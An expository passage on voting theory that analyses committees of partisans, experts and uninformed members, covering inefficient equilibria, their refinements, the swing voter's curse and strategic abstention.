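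Repeated play could produce a convention without any explicit agreement. Once the non-experts happen to vote in one of the ten efficient ways, nobody gains by changing. But they may struggle to tell that they have done so. If the state is a, A wins both under an efficient arrangement and when all four non-experts always vote A. The results differ only in state b, and a board that declines to buy a competitor may never find out what the competitor was worth. A published record of who voted for what would help, since members could then see whether the non-experts had cancelled the partisans' lead. Laboratory experiments give some evidence of how often groups coordinate.

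### Talking before the vote

If the expert learns the state before the members meet, she can announce the right option. If all five independents vote for it, A wins by seven votes in state a, and B wins by three in state b. The non-experts all act the same way, so they no longer need to divide up roles. The result is also safer than under the ten silent arrangements, because no single member can change it.

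Talk can have an even larger effect in a committee without partisans. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) studies juries whose members can exchange cheap-talk messages before voting, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to a vote. A defendant is convicted if at least r of the n jurors vote to convict. The set of possible equilibrium outcomes can depend on r when jurors cannot talk, but when they can, it is the same for every rule except the two that require a unanimous vote to convict (r = n) or to acquit (r = 1).

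The proof replaces the votes in any equilibrium with unanimous ones. The jurors need only one round of public messages to work out which verdict the original equilibrium would have produced, and then they all vote for that verdict. Since the rule does not require unanimity, no single juror can change the result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. A juror's reasons for being honest in the discussion depend on how her message affects the verdict, and that effect is the same for every r.

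*Deliberation and Voting Rules* explains that the result relies on unanimous voting being part of an equilibrium and does not guarantee that jurors reveal everything they know. The result also allows a juror to vote for a verdict she dislikes because her vote makes no difference. A partisan who did this would be using a weakly dominated strategy. Gerardi and Yariv give an example with twelve jurors who have no private information, nine of whom want an acquittal and three a conviction. If jurors can use dominated strategies, any probability of conviction is possible in equilibrium for every r from 2 to 11. Otherwise, they vote for the verdict they prefer, so talk has no effect and the outcome depends on the voting rule, with a conviction when r is 3 or less and an acquittal when it is higher.

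Gerardi and Yariv recover their result without dominated strategies by assuming, among other things, that each juror could be led to prefer either verdict by information the others might hold. They argue that jury selection removes people who do not fit this description. This version of the theorem does not apply to the committee of nine, because five of its members do not fit: the four partisans, whom no evidence would sway, and the expert, who has nothing to learn from the others. The expert's announcement works there simply because the five independents can overcome the partisans' lead on their own.

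Dhillon and colleagues have two reservations about relying on talk. One is that a game with cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listeners ignore the expert's messages. She then has no reason to make her messages informative, so the listeners are right to ignore them. Eliminating dominated strategies does not rule out this equilibrium, because the expert's best message depends on how the listeners will interpret it. If they took "a" to mean b, she would have to say "b" to tell them that the state was a.

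This objection to talk is weak in the committee of nine. The members know who the expert is and that she wants the right outcome, and they share a language in which "a" means a. Believing her is a much more obvious convention than any particular assignment of roles.

The other reservation is that partisans may misreport what they know. Suppose members submit reports before the vote and the committee publishes only the totals. If more reports of a make other members more inclined to vote A, A-partisans will report a whatever they know, and the totals become less informative.

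The damage this does depends on what the members know about one another. In the committee of nine, they know that three reports of a and one of b come from partisans, so they can subtract these and are left with five reports from independents. If all five are honest and q is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.82. The non-experts would do better to submit nothing, because the expert's report would then be the only unknown one and the totals would reveal the state.

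Talk is much less reliable when members cannot tell who the partisans are, because an A-partisan can then claim to be an expert who has seen signal a. Gerardi and Yariv cite Coughlan's (2000) result that members report honestly in a straw poll before the vote only if their preferences are close enough. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that honest reporting can be an equilibrium even when members are likely to want different things, but only if members of every preference type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. This condition fails when partisans expect to be outnumbered.

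## Inefficient equilibria in which similar voters act alike

If the non-experts cannot talk and have no convention for dividing up roles, the simplest plan is for all of them to do the same thing, since none of them then has to work out which role is hers. But some of these plans are equilibria with bad results. For example, if all four non-experts in the committee of nine always vote A, A wins in both states, and none of them can change that alone.

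### When everyone follows the same plan

Suppose the non-experts all vote A, all vote B or all abstain, whatever their signals. As before, the options are labelled so that z is at least zero, and there is at least one expert. Assume also that the number of independents exceeds the partisans' lead, so that an efficient vote is possible. Partisans and experts already vote in a way that is never worse for them than any alternative, so each plan is an equilibrium if no single non-expert can improve the result by changing what she does. She can change A's lead by two votes by switching between A and B, or by one vote by starting or ceasing to abstain.

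If all non-experts vote A, A leads by z + k + u in state a and by z − k + u in state b. The result can be wrong only in state b. If A's lead there is three or more, A still wins after one non-expert switches to B, so no non-expert can gain by changing their vote. If the lead is zero, one or two, a single non-expert can improve the result by voting B or abstaining. If the lead is negative, B, the experts' choice, already wins.

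If the similar voters all vote B, the committee can choose the wrong option only in state a, where A's lead is z + k − u. If B is ahead by three or more in that state, the plan is an inefficient equilibrium, because one voter switching to A cannot change the result.

If all abstain, A leads by z + k in state a and by z − k in state b. If the experts outnumber the partisans' lead (k > z), the right option wins in both states. If k = z, the vote in state b is tied, and one vote for B breaks the tie. If k = z − 1, A wins state b by one vote, and one vote for B creates a tie. A's lead in state b is too large for any single abstainer to change the result only if k is z − 2 or less.

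| Plan of all non-experts | Inefficient equilibrium | No equilibrium | Efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote A | u ≥ k − z + 3 | u from k − z to k − z + 2 | u ≤ k − z − 1 |
| Vote B | u ≥ k + z + 3 | u from k + z to k + z + 2 | u ≤ k + z − 1 |
| Abstain | k ≤ z − 2 | k = z or k = z − 1 | k ≥ z + 1 |

The first two plans are inefficient equilibria whenever the number of non-experts exceeds a certain threshold, so adding members doesn't help, however good their signals are. Dhillon and colleagues also point out that when everyone votes for the same option, the committee's total information can grow without bound while its decisions get no better. In Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, members vote sincerely and decisions improve as the committee grows.

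### Correcting the second part of Proposition 6

In the second part of Proposition 6, Dhillon and colleagues state that it is an inefficient equilibrium for all non-experts to abstain whenever the partisans' lead exceeds the number of experts. They also state that there are inefficient symmetric equilibria in which A always wins and others in which B always wins. In the proof, they work out which option wins under each plan, but they do not check whether one voter could gain by departing from it.

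The paper's nine-member example refutes the claim about abstention. It has one expert and a partisan lead of two, so k is z − 1. If all four non-experts abstain, A wins by three votes in state a and by one in state b. If one of them votes B instead, A still wins in state a, but state b becomes a tie, and the committee's probability of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A fourth A-partisan would make the claim true, because A would lead by two votes in state b and one vote for B would not produce a tie.

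In the same committee, it is not an equilibrium for all the non-experts to vote B, because a non-expert who expects the other three to vote B should vote A. The proof requires only that u exceed k + z, which holds here (4 > 3), but the committee would need six non-experts for this to be an equilibrium.

All the non-experts voting A is an equilibrium. A wins by seven votes in state a and by five in state b. If one non-expert switches to B, A still wins, by five votes in state a and by three in state b.

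With its probable misprint corrected, the proposition assumes that u is at least k + z + 1. It is then an inefficient equilibrium for all non-experts to vote A whenever the partisans' lead is at least one. For all of them to vote B in equilibrium, there must be two more non-experts than the assumption guarantees. If the partisans are evenly balanced, either equilibrium requires at least k + 3 non-experts. So Dhillon and colleagues are right that inefficient equilibria are common without delegation, but in small committees they count some that do not exist.

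### All 81 combinations

The result depends only on m, so it is easy to check all 81 signal-ignoring combinations in the committee of nine.

| m | Combinations | A's lead in state a | A's lead in state b | Result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | −1 | −3 | B always wins | No |
| −3 | 4 | 0 | −2 | Tie in state a | No |
| −2 | 10 | 1 | −1 | Right option always wins | Yes |
| −1 | 16 | 2 | 0 | Tie in state b | No |
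| 0 | 19 | 3 | 1 | A always wins | No |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | A always wins | No |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 | A always wins | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | A always wins | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 | A always wins | Yes |

Of the 81 combinations, 25 are equilibria. Ten of these are efficient, and in the other 15 A wins whatever the state. There is no equilibrium in which B always wins.

One of the fifteen bad equilibria is symmetric, with all four non-experts voting A. In the others, three vote A and one abstains (four ways), two vote A and two abstain (six ways), or three vote A and one votes B (four ways). Non-experts can therefore take different roles and still get the worst result. If two vote and two abstain, the committee is always right when the two vote B and right only half the time when they vote A, and both are equilibria.

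In all fifteen inefficient equilibria, A leads by at least three votes in state b, so no single non-expert is pivotal. The non-experts would all prefer a different result, but none can bring it about alone. The inefficiency therefore doesn't come from voters acting alike. Symmetric behaviour can even be efficient, as when experts outnumber the partisans' lead and all the non-experts abstain.

Larger committees have a higher proportion of these equilibria. With eight non-experts and everyone else unchanged, there are 1,756 inefficient signal-ignoring equilibria and 784 efficient ones. A always wins in 1,711 of the inefficient equilibria, and B always wins in the remaining 45. These counts do not measure how likely a committee is to end up in either kind of equilibrium, since its members do not pick a combination at random.

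### Inefficient equilibria with pivotal voters

Non-experts can also act alike while using their signals. Each has six strategies that survive elimination, and the next table gives the result when all four non-experts use the same one, again assuming that the states are equally likely and q is 0.6.

| Strategy all four use | Probability of a right decision | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote A | 0.5 | Yes |
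| Always vote B | 0.5 | No |
| Always abstain | 0.5 | No |
| Vote sincerely | 0.725 | No |
| Vote A after signal a, abstain after signal b | 0.5 | No |
| Abstain after signal a, vote B after signal b | 0.898 | Yes |

The last strategy does well because it both offsets the partisans' votes and uses the signals. Each non-expert votes B about half the time, so on average the four cancel the partisans' lead of two. They also vote B more often in state b, when B votes are useful. In state a, the committee is right if at most two of them vote B and ties if three do. In state b, it is right if at least two vote B and ties if only one does.

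To see that this is an equilibrium, take one non-expert and suppose the other three follow the strategy. Compared with abstaining, her vote for B does harm in state a if at least two of the others vote B, which has probability 0.352. It does good in state b if at most one of them votes B, which also has probability 0.352. In all these cases her vote creates or breaks a tie, so the gain or loss is the same size. Her best choice therefore depends only on her signal, and she should vote B after signal b and abstain after signal a.

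Voting A is even worse. It helps in state a only if all three others vote B, which has probability 0.064, and it hurts in state b if one or two of them vote B, which has probability 0.72. The risk of hurting outweighs the chance of helping even after signal a.

The same strategy is an equilibrium for every q between one half and 1. At q = 0.9 the committee is right with probability 0.998. Dhillon and colleagues write that equilibria requiring less coordination "frequently lead to inefficient outcomes". This equilibrium is inefficient, but the loss can be much smaller than when everyone votes A.

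Inefficient equilibria with pivotal voters need not be symmetric either. Suppose two non-experts always vote B and the other two vote sincerely. The two votes for B cancel the partisans' lead, so the majority among the expert and the two sincere voters decides the outcome. The committee is wrong only if both sincere voters have the wrong signal, so it is right with probability 0.84.

Both sincere voters should abstain and leave the decision to the expert. But if only one abstains, the other's mistakes produce ties, and the probability of a right decision falls to 0.8. The pair who always vote B have no reason to change either. When one of them has seen signal a, her vote is needed in state b with weight 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 and does harm in state a with weight 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Here every voter is pivotal with some probability, but no one changes her vote because two voters would have to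 change together to improve the outcome.

### What happens if voters make mistakes

An equilibrium in which nobody is pivotal looks fragile, because a non-expert who votes A with everybody else would do just as well by voting B. But always voting A survives the elimination of dominated strategies, so a stricter test is needed.

In *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule*, Messner and Polborn (2005) suppose that each vote has a small probability of going uncounted, because of a voter's mistake or a counting error, and ask whether everyone's strategy is still a best reply.

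They show with an example that this test can reject equilibria in undominated strategies. Eleven voters choose among candidates A, B and C by plurality. Two rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and six rank them C, A, B. The first five vote for B, and the six who like B least split evenly between A and C, so B wins with five votes to three for each of the others. Nobody votes for his worst candidate, and no single voter can stop B from winning. But if one of the six switches from A to C, C has four votes, and B would tie with C after losing one vote. When votes sometimes go missing, that voter does better by switching, so the equilibrium fails the test.

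The same reasoning applies to the committee when all four non-experts vote A. It is simplest to suppose that each member, with a small probability, votes for the opposite option by mistake. Consider one non-expert and the eight other members:

- In state a, seven of the others intend to vote A and one intends to vote B. A tie requires three mistakes.
- In state b, the expert votes B, so six intend to vote A and two intend to vote B. Two mistakes are enough for a tie.

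With an error rate of 1%, the others tie with probability 0.000033 in state a and 0.0014 in state b, about 42 times as often. A non-expert who has seen signal a thinks state a somewhat more likely, but not by enough to offset this ratio, so she should vote B. Her colleagues should do the same, and the equilibrium fails. With Messner and Polborn's lost votes, the corresponding numbers are five in state a and three in state b, so the conclusion is the same. Uncertainty about how many people will vote can also make a member pivotal when she would not otherwise be.

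The other fourteen bad equilibria fail too. Because of the expert's vote, A's lead is always two votes larger in state a than in state b. Making a non-expert pivotal therefore takes at least one more mistake in state a than in state b, so when mistakes are rare enough, non-experts who vote A should switch to B.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection is a more lenient test. *Analysis of trembling hand perfect equilibria in quantum games* (2007) defines an equilibrium as perfect if its strategies are best replies along at least one sequence of ever smaller errors in which every player uses every strategy with positive probability. Members' error rates can differ greatly, so an equilibrium that fails when everyone is equally likely to err might pass Selten's test when some members err more often than others.

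No pattern of mistakes rescues the fifteen. If mistakes by some set of members would make a non-expert pivotal in state a, mistakes by a smaller subset of them would make her pivotal in state b, because A's lead is smaller there. A non-expert's mistakes could depend on his signal and so be more common in state a, but by a factor of at most q/(1 − q), since both signals occur in both states. The probability of the extra mistake required in state a tends to zero, which eventually outweighs any such factor.

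In the committee, trembling-hand perfection removes every signal-ignoring equilibrium in which A always wins. It usually rules out less in voting games. Messner and Polborn cite Francesco De Sinopoli, who found that in plurality elections perfection can rule out at most one candidate as the winner, the one who would lose to each of the others in a two-way vote.

All ten efficient equilibria survive the test because they are strict, so no voter gains by changing strategy when mistakes are rare enough. The two inefficient equilibria with pivotal voters described above survive for the same reason, with probabilities of a right decision near 0.898 and 0.84. The test therefore removes the worst equilibria but does not guarantee an efficient one.

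It also does not determine what happens when the non-experts stop voting A. If three of them switch to B, the committee reaches an efficient equilibrium, but if all four do, it is no better off than before.

The incentive to switch is also very small. With 1% errors, a non-expert with signal a who votes B instead of A raises the probability of a correct decision by about 0.0005. A slight reluctance to vote against her own signal, or against the rest of the board, could outweigh this gain. The argument is most convincing for members who care only about the decision, or who have real doubts about how their colleagues will vote.

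### What happens if voters can change together

The fifteen bad equilibria persist because no single non-expert can change the result, so another test is to let several non-experts change their strategies together. Messner and Polborn describe two versions of this test. In Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, no group of players can make all its members better off by changing strategies together. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston considered this too demanding, because a group might agree on a change that some of its members would then want to abandon. Their coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand agreements that no smaller group within the coalition would break through a similarly stable agreement of its own.

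If all four non-experts vote A, two of them gain nothing by switching to B together, since A still wins by one vote in state b. Three of them together can get the right result in both states, and none of the three would want to break the agreement, because they already have the highest possible payoff. This equilibrium therefore fails both tests. In the other fourteen bad equilibria, two members are enough to improve the result.

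The inefficient equilibria with pivotal voters also fail. In the first example, all four non-experts can move together to one of the efficient arrangements. In the second, the two sincere voters need only abstain together. More generally, the independents all want the same thing, so they have a reason to change together in any equilibrium that falls short of the best result.

The ten efficient equilibria pass even Aumann's test. The independents already get the right outcome every time, so they cannot gain by joining a coalition. Partisans cannot gain by forming one without them, because they already vote for their own sides and opposing partisans disagree about which option should win.

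These tests make the efficient equilibria look much more plausible, but they assume that members can coordinate, which is what is in doubt. If the non-experts could meet and agree on a joint change, they could have agreed on an efficient arrangement in the first place. The tests suit a board whose members talk freely before meetings much better than one whose members vote without consulting each other.

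Messner and Polborn justify the assumption with the example of political parties. In their model, a leader recommends a candidate to all voters with the same preferences, and leaders can talk to one another beforehand. This solves the problem in an election where like-minded voters only have to agree on whom to support.

Giving all four non-experts the same instruction does not solve the problem in the committee of nine. If the chair told them all to vote A, all to vote B or all to abstain, the committee would be right only half the time. If each non-expert must act on her own signal alone, without randomising, the best common instruction is to abstain after signal a and vote B after signal b, which makes the committee right with probability 0.898. For the committee to be right every time, the chair would have to name two non-experts to vote B and tell the other two to abstain.

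## Abstention and the swing voter's curse

In six of the ten efficient arrangements of the committee of nine, two non-experts abstain although voting would take no effort or expense. Many people do the same in public elections. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. The effort of getting to the polling station can't explain the gap, because those who voted for governor had already made the trip. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, start from these figures and offer another explanation, that a voter who knows little may do harm by cancelling the vote of someone who knows more.

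### What a vote adds to abstaining

Suppose a voter wants the right option to win and thinks the state is a with probability p. Compared with abstaining, voting for A raises A's chance of winning by one half if the other votes are tied or put A one behind. This increase is good in state a and bad in state b. Voting for B does the same for B if the other votes are tied or put A one ahead.

Write tie(a), ahead(a) and behind(a) for the probabilities, in state a, that the others tie, that A is one ahead and that A is one behind, and similarly for state b. Then:

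- gain from voting A = ½ × [p × (tie(a) + behind(a)) − (1 − p) × (tie(b) + behind(b))]
- gain from voting B = ½ × [(1 − p) × (tie(b) + ahead(b)) − p × (tie(a) + ahead(a))]

When we add the two gains, the ties drop out, because a vote for A and a vote for B have opposite effects in a tie. What remains is

½ × [p × (behind(a) − ahead(a)) + (1 − p) × (ahead(b) − behind(b))].

A is the right option in state a and B in state b, so the expression in brackets is the probability that the right option is one vote behind minus the probability that it is one vote ahead. If the voter is indifferent between voting A and voting B, each gain is a quarter of this difference. So if the right option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one behind, both gains are negative and she strictly prefers to abstain.

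When the right option is one vote ahead, a voter can change the result only by voting for the wrong one, and when it is one vote behind, only by voting for the right one. The first case is more common if the other voters know more than she does. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this the swing voter's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner of an oil lease learns from winning that every other bidder thought it was worth less.

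This applies even to a voter who isn't indifferent. Suppose that in the committee of nine Carla and Deniz vote B while Emil and Farah abstain. Without Emil, A is one ahead in state a and one behind in state b, so the right option is always one ahead. Voting A would lower his expected payoff by (1 − p)/2, and voting B would lower it by p/2. His vote changes the result only when he is wrong, so he should abstain even if he is 99% sure of the state.

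### An electorate of unknown size

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's introductory example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be cheap or expensive. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters think there is a 0.9 probability that the alternative is expensive.

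If all the uninformed voters follow the odds and vote for the status quo, one of them can be pivotal only if somebody else votes for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only when the alternative is cheap. She should therefore vote for the alternative, although she thinks it is probably the worse choice. But if all the uninformed voters vote for the alternative, each of them would rather vote for the status quo. If they all abstain, an uninformed voter can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by voting against that person. Abstaining is then strictly better than either vote, even though the status quo is the better choice with probability 0.9.

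The full model adds partisans. The electorate comes from N + 1 independent draws, each of which produces an A-partisan, a B-partisan, an independent or nobody, with commonly known probabilities. Some independents learn the state for certain and correspond to experts, while the others learn nothing and correspond to non-experts with q = 0.5. Feddersen and Pesendorfer consider only symmetric equilibria.

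Their Proposition 1 states that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting A and voting B strictly prefers to abstain. It assumes that a draw can produce an expert or nobody, each with positive probability, and that no voter uses a strictly dominated strategy. The proof in their 1995 manuscript relies on the claim that, in each state, the right option is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind. This claim can fail if one side has many more partisans.

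For example, suppose there are two other draws, and each produces an A-partisan with probability 0.6, an expert with probability 0.1 and nobody with probability 0.3. In state b, B is one vote ahead with probability 0.06 and one behind with probability 0.36. In state a, A is one ahead with probability 0.42 and never behind. An uninformed voter is indifferent between voting for A and voting for B if the prior probability of state a is 7/12. At that prior, the right option is one ahead with overall probability 0.27 and one behind with probability 0.15, so she still prefers to abstain.

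The proposition is true in general for the same reason. A voter who is indifferent between A and B must think the choice between them is equally likely to matter in either state. If A has many more partisans, the vote is more lopsided in state a, where the experts join them. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the share of pivotal cases in which the leading option is one ahead. The right option's one-vote leads in state a therefore outweigh its one-vote deficits in state b.

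### Why uncertain numbers matter

Every voter in this model has some chance of being pivotal, if only because she may be the only person drawn. A partisan is therefore strictly better off voting for his side than doing anything else, and an expert is strictly better off voting for the right option.

A committee whose members know exactly who will vote lacks this property, which is why all four non-experts voting A is an equilibrium in the committee of nine. Uncertain attendance removes this equilibrium, just as lost votes did in the previous section. If each of the other eight members misses the meeting with probability 0.1, a non-expert who switches to B raises the chance of a right decision by 0.007 in state b and lowers it by less than 0.0001 in state a.

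Uncertainty about the number of voters also undermines conventions such as seniority. Nobody could follow such a convention in a large electorate, which is a good reason to look at symmetric equilibria.

### Large elections

Suppose A has more partisans than B. Let d be the difference between the two partisan groups' expected shares of the electorate, and let s be the expected share of uninformed independents. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that in a large electorate:

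- if s is less than d, all the uninformed independents vote B;
- if s is greater than d, each votes B with a probability close to d/s and otherwise abstains.

If the partisan groups are the same size, d is zero and nearly all the uninformed independents abstain.

The prior doesn't appear in these results because, in a large electorate, a tie is far more likely in the state where the expected vote is closer, and this difference outweighs any fixed prior short of certainty. Uninformed voters are willing to mix between voting and abstaining only if the expected vote is about equally close in both states, which requires their votes to cancel the partisans' lead.

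Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate of two partisan groups, of 36% and 28%, and 36% independents. A winning margin of 5% implies that about a tenth of the independents are informed. About a quarter of the uninformed ones vote for the smaller party and the rest abstain, so 24% of the electorate doesn't vote and turnout among independents is about a third. This is close to the 37% of American independents who said in surveys that they had voted in the 1990 midterm elections. But every partisan votes in the model, whereas only 53 to 55% of strong and weak partisans said they had voted.

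As the electorate grows, the probability that the election has the same winner as it would if everyone were fully informed approaches 1, despite the abstention. Once the uninformed voters cancel the partisans' lead, the experts give the right option an expected lead that grows in proportion to the electorate, while chance variation in the vote grows only with the square root of the electorate's size. If the uninformed voters are too few to cancel the partisans' lead, they all vote B, and the right option still wins as long as the independents together outnumber that lead. If they do not, the larger partisan group wins, as it would if everyone knew the state. The only exception to this convergence is when the independents' expected share exactly equals d.

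The low chance that a vote will matter does not explain abstention here. If more independents become informed, turnout rises, although the expected margin of victory grows and a single vote becomes even less likely to decide the result. A model based on the cost of voting would normally predict turnout to fall.

### The same mixing in the committee of nine

Uninformed voters in a large election don't need to agree on who will vote, because when each decides at random, about the right number of them vote. Random choice works less well in a small committee, where the number who vote can easily be too high or too low.

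Suppose the two states are equally likely and the four non-experts have q = 0.5, so their signals are uninformative. They need to cancel a partisan lead of two, so let each vote B with probability 1/2 and otherwise abstain.

| Votes for B | Probability | A's lead in state a | A's lead in state b | Probability of a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 2 | 0 | 3/4 |
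| 2 | 6/16 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 | −2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −1 | −3 | 1/2 |

Overall the committee is right with probability 13/16, or about 0.81.

To check that this is an equilibrium, consider one non-expert. Her three colleagues cast 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes for B with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. So tie(a) is 1/8, ahead(a) is 3/8 and behind(a) is 0, while tie(b) is 3/8, ahead(b) is 1/8 and behind(b) is 3/8. With p = 1/2, the gain from voting B is zero and the gain from voting A is −5/32. She is therefore indifferent between voting B and abstaining, and prefers both to voting A.

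Four uninformed non-experts can't raise the probability of a right decision above 13/16 with any strategy they all share. The equilibrium is also the limit of one in the previous section, where each non-expert abstains after signal a and votes B after signal b. When q falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the signal becomes a coin toss and the probability of a right decision drops from 0.898 to 13/16.

If the rules forbid abstention, the non-experts can only mix between A and B, and the committee is right in both states only if three of them vote B and one votes A. If each votes B with probability β, the probability of this split is 4β³(1 − β), which peaks at 27/64 when β = 3/4. With any other split, the same option wins in both states, so the committee is right half the time. At β = 3/4, its overall probability of being right is therefore 91/128, or about 0.71. Voting B with probability 3/4 is also an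 equilibrium, because a vote is then equally likely to matter in the two states.

The non-experts reach the ideal total more often when they cannot abstain (27/64, or 0.42) than when they can (6/16, or 0.375), but abstention still helps because it makes near misses less harmful. If one member too many or too few votes B, the vote is tied in one state and gives the right result in the other. Without abstention, the smallest possible error is two votes, which is enough to make the same option win in both states.

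With assigned roles, the committee can always decide correctly under either rule, because four of the ten efficient arrangements involve no abstention. The losses of 3/16 and 37/128 therefore come from having no way to assign roles.

This loss of accuracy depends on how many experts there are to offset the non-experts' errors. With eight non-experts and still only one expert, the equilibrium probability of voting B is about 0.24, and the committee is right with probability 0.775, lower than with four non-experts. But if every group in the original committee is ten times as large, with 30 A-partisans, 10 B-partisans, 10 experts and 40 non-experts, mixing equally between B and abstention is still an equilibrium, and the committee is right with probability 0.999. The number of non-experts voting B can then differ from the ideal by up to nine without changing the result. So Feddersen and Pesendorfer's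 result for large elections depends on the number of experts growing with the electorate.

### When a committee cannot do without abstention

In the committee of nine, a vote for A and a vote for B cancel, so they can replace two abstentions. Abstentions can't always be replaced this way. Suppose one non-expert leaves, so that z is 2, there is one expert, and u is 3. For the committee to always be right, the non-experts' net vote m must be −2, but m is odd if all three vote. The best they can do by all voting is to produce a tie in one state, for example by all choosing B, and the committee is then right with probability 3/4. If two vote B and the third abstains, it is always right.

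With one expert, this problem arises whenever the committee has an even number of members. With two or more experts, several neighbouring values of m work, some odd and some even, so whenever an efficient vote is possible, it is possible without abstention.

Compulsory voting does less damage if members can cast a blank ballot. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro predict that adding an explicit "nil" option to the ballot will reduce uninformed votes and improve expected results under both voluntary and compulsory voting. Their laboratory data support this.

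### Degrees of expertise

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, independents are either fully informed or uninformed. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) lets expertise vary continuously. Each voter knows the precision q of her own signal, which can be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. The model has no partisans, the two states are equally likely, and the number of voters is random.

Let R be the probability that an extra vote for the right option changes the result, and W the probability that an extra vote for the wrong option does. A voter with precision q gains qR − (1 − q)W by following her signal instead of abstaining. She should vote if q is at least T = W/(R + W). The right option tends to be ahead, so W is larger than R and T is above one half. Voters with useful but weak information therefore abstain.

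One might expect T to approach 1 as the electorate grows, since even someone who is right 99% of the time will eventually have thousands of better-informed peers. McMurray shows that this does not happen under fairly general conditions. The right option's expected lead grows with the electorate, but so does the variance of that lead, so the difference between being one ahead and one behind never becomes overwhelming evidence. In the limit, W/R is the square root of the ratio of right votes to wrong votes. If r is the average precision of those who vote, the threshold satisfies

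r = T² / (T² + (1 − T)²).

If precisions are spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, r is (1 + T)/2 and the solution is T = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Turnout is then 59%, and some people below the average precision of 0.75 vote. Turnout is 52% in a second example and 56% in a third, where even the best-informed person is right only 51% of the time.

McMurray also considers an electorate in which a fifth of the people are infallible and the rest have evenly spread precisions. He calculates a threshold of 0.75 and a turnout of 60%, but he weights the infallible people by their share of the electorate, whereas r depends on their share of those who vote. With the right weights, the threshold is 0.79 and turnout is about 54%. Moderately informed people still vote in this example, but the correction shows an exception to his claim that they always do. If at least half the electorate is infallible and the rest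 have evenly spread precisions, the threshold T approaches 1.

In this model, equilibrium turnout is also the best turnout. The argument uses McLennan's theorem, which applies because everyone has the same goal. Compulsory voting would make decisions worse because it adds the least reliable votes and gives them the same weight as the others. Discouraging people just above the threshold from voting would also make decisions worse. Unlike the committee of nine, this electorate cannot improve on its symmetric equilibrium by assigning roles, because the voters are drawn at random from an unlimited pool and behave alike in every equilibrium.

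When a person is better informed, she is more willing to vote but her peers are more willing to abstain, so turnout may fall when an electorate becomes better informed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999), in *Abstention in Elections with Asymmetric Information and Diverse Preferences*, had already found that this could happen when voters want different things.

### Abstention as trust in other voters

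Leaving a decision to better-informed voters makes sense only if they share your goals. In *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, Kim and Fey (2005) add a second, smaller group of independents who want the outcome not to match the state. The curse applies only to the larger group. An uninformed member of the smaller group who is indifferent between the two options strictly prefers voting for either one to abstaining, because the informed voters, on balance, vote against her interests. Elections can then fail to combine information no matter how large they are, and in one state as many as two thirds of the electorate may dislike the result.

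*Voting in the Dark* (2025) reports a similar pattern among American voters. In less prominent races, uninformed people guess instead of abstaining when they believe well-informed people have different aims from their own.

Abstention might reveal whether people trust one another. *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention* (McMurray, 2010) ranked American survey respondents by education, age, income and political knowledge against others in the same state and year. A person's rank predicted whether she voted. Once McMurray controlled for rank, her absolute level of information made no significant difference.

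*Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (McMurray 2025) extends the test to presidential election years from 1948 to 2020. Interviewers rated on a five-point scale how well informed each respondent seemed. A respondent rated one level higher was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. If a tenth of the other voters in her state moved from the low levels to the high ones, she was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote. The effect also appears among people who had already voted for president and were deciding whether to vote for Congress on the same ballot, which takes little extra effort. McMurray concludes that voters behave as if they share goals with their fellow citizens and accept that others may know better.

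The data fit the theory, but they have another possible explanation. If interviewers in some states are more generous than in others, a respondent with a given rating knows less in a state where ratings are high, and she may stay at home for that reason alone. McMurray finds the same pattern when he measures information by education or age, which interviewers cannot inflate, but education has a similar problem. A high-school diploma may indicate more political knowledge in a place and time where few people have one, so a person's rank could be a better measure of what she knows than her years of schooling. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to control what each voter knows and what she believes about the others. This is easier in a laboratory, where *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* finds that voters act as if they are aware of the curse.

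## Abstention when no voter is certain

In the committee of nine, a non-expert who abstains withholds a signal that nobody needs, because the expert already knows the state. If no member is certain, that signal might have corrected someone else's mistake, so abstaining can lose useful information. It can still help, because a vote based on a weak signal counts as much as one based on a strong signal.

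Suppose there are no partisans, the two states are equally likely and every member wants the right outcome. The expert's signal is right with probability r and each non-expert's with probability q, where q < r < 1.

### The best use of everyone's signals

A committee like this cannot choose correctly every time, because all its signals may be wrong at once. The natural standard is the best decision one person could make after seeing every signal. By this standard, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, define a committee as efficient if, for every combination of signals, it makes the decision with the highest expected payoff given those signals. Here that is the option more likely to be right.

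Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied which voting rule achieves this. One of their examples is a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but differ in judgment. The best rule is a weighted majority. Everyone votes sincerely, and the vote of a member with precision q has the weight

log(q/(1 − q)).

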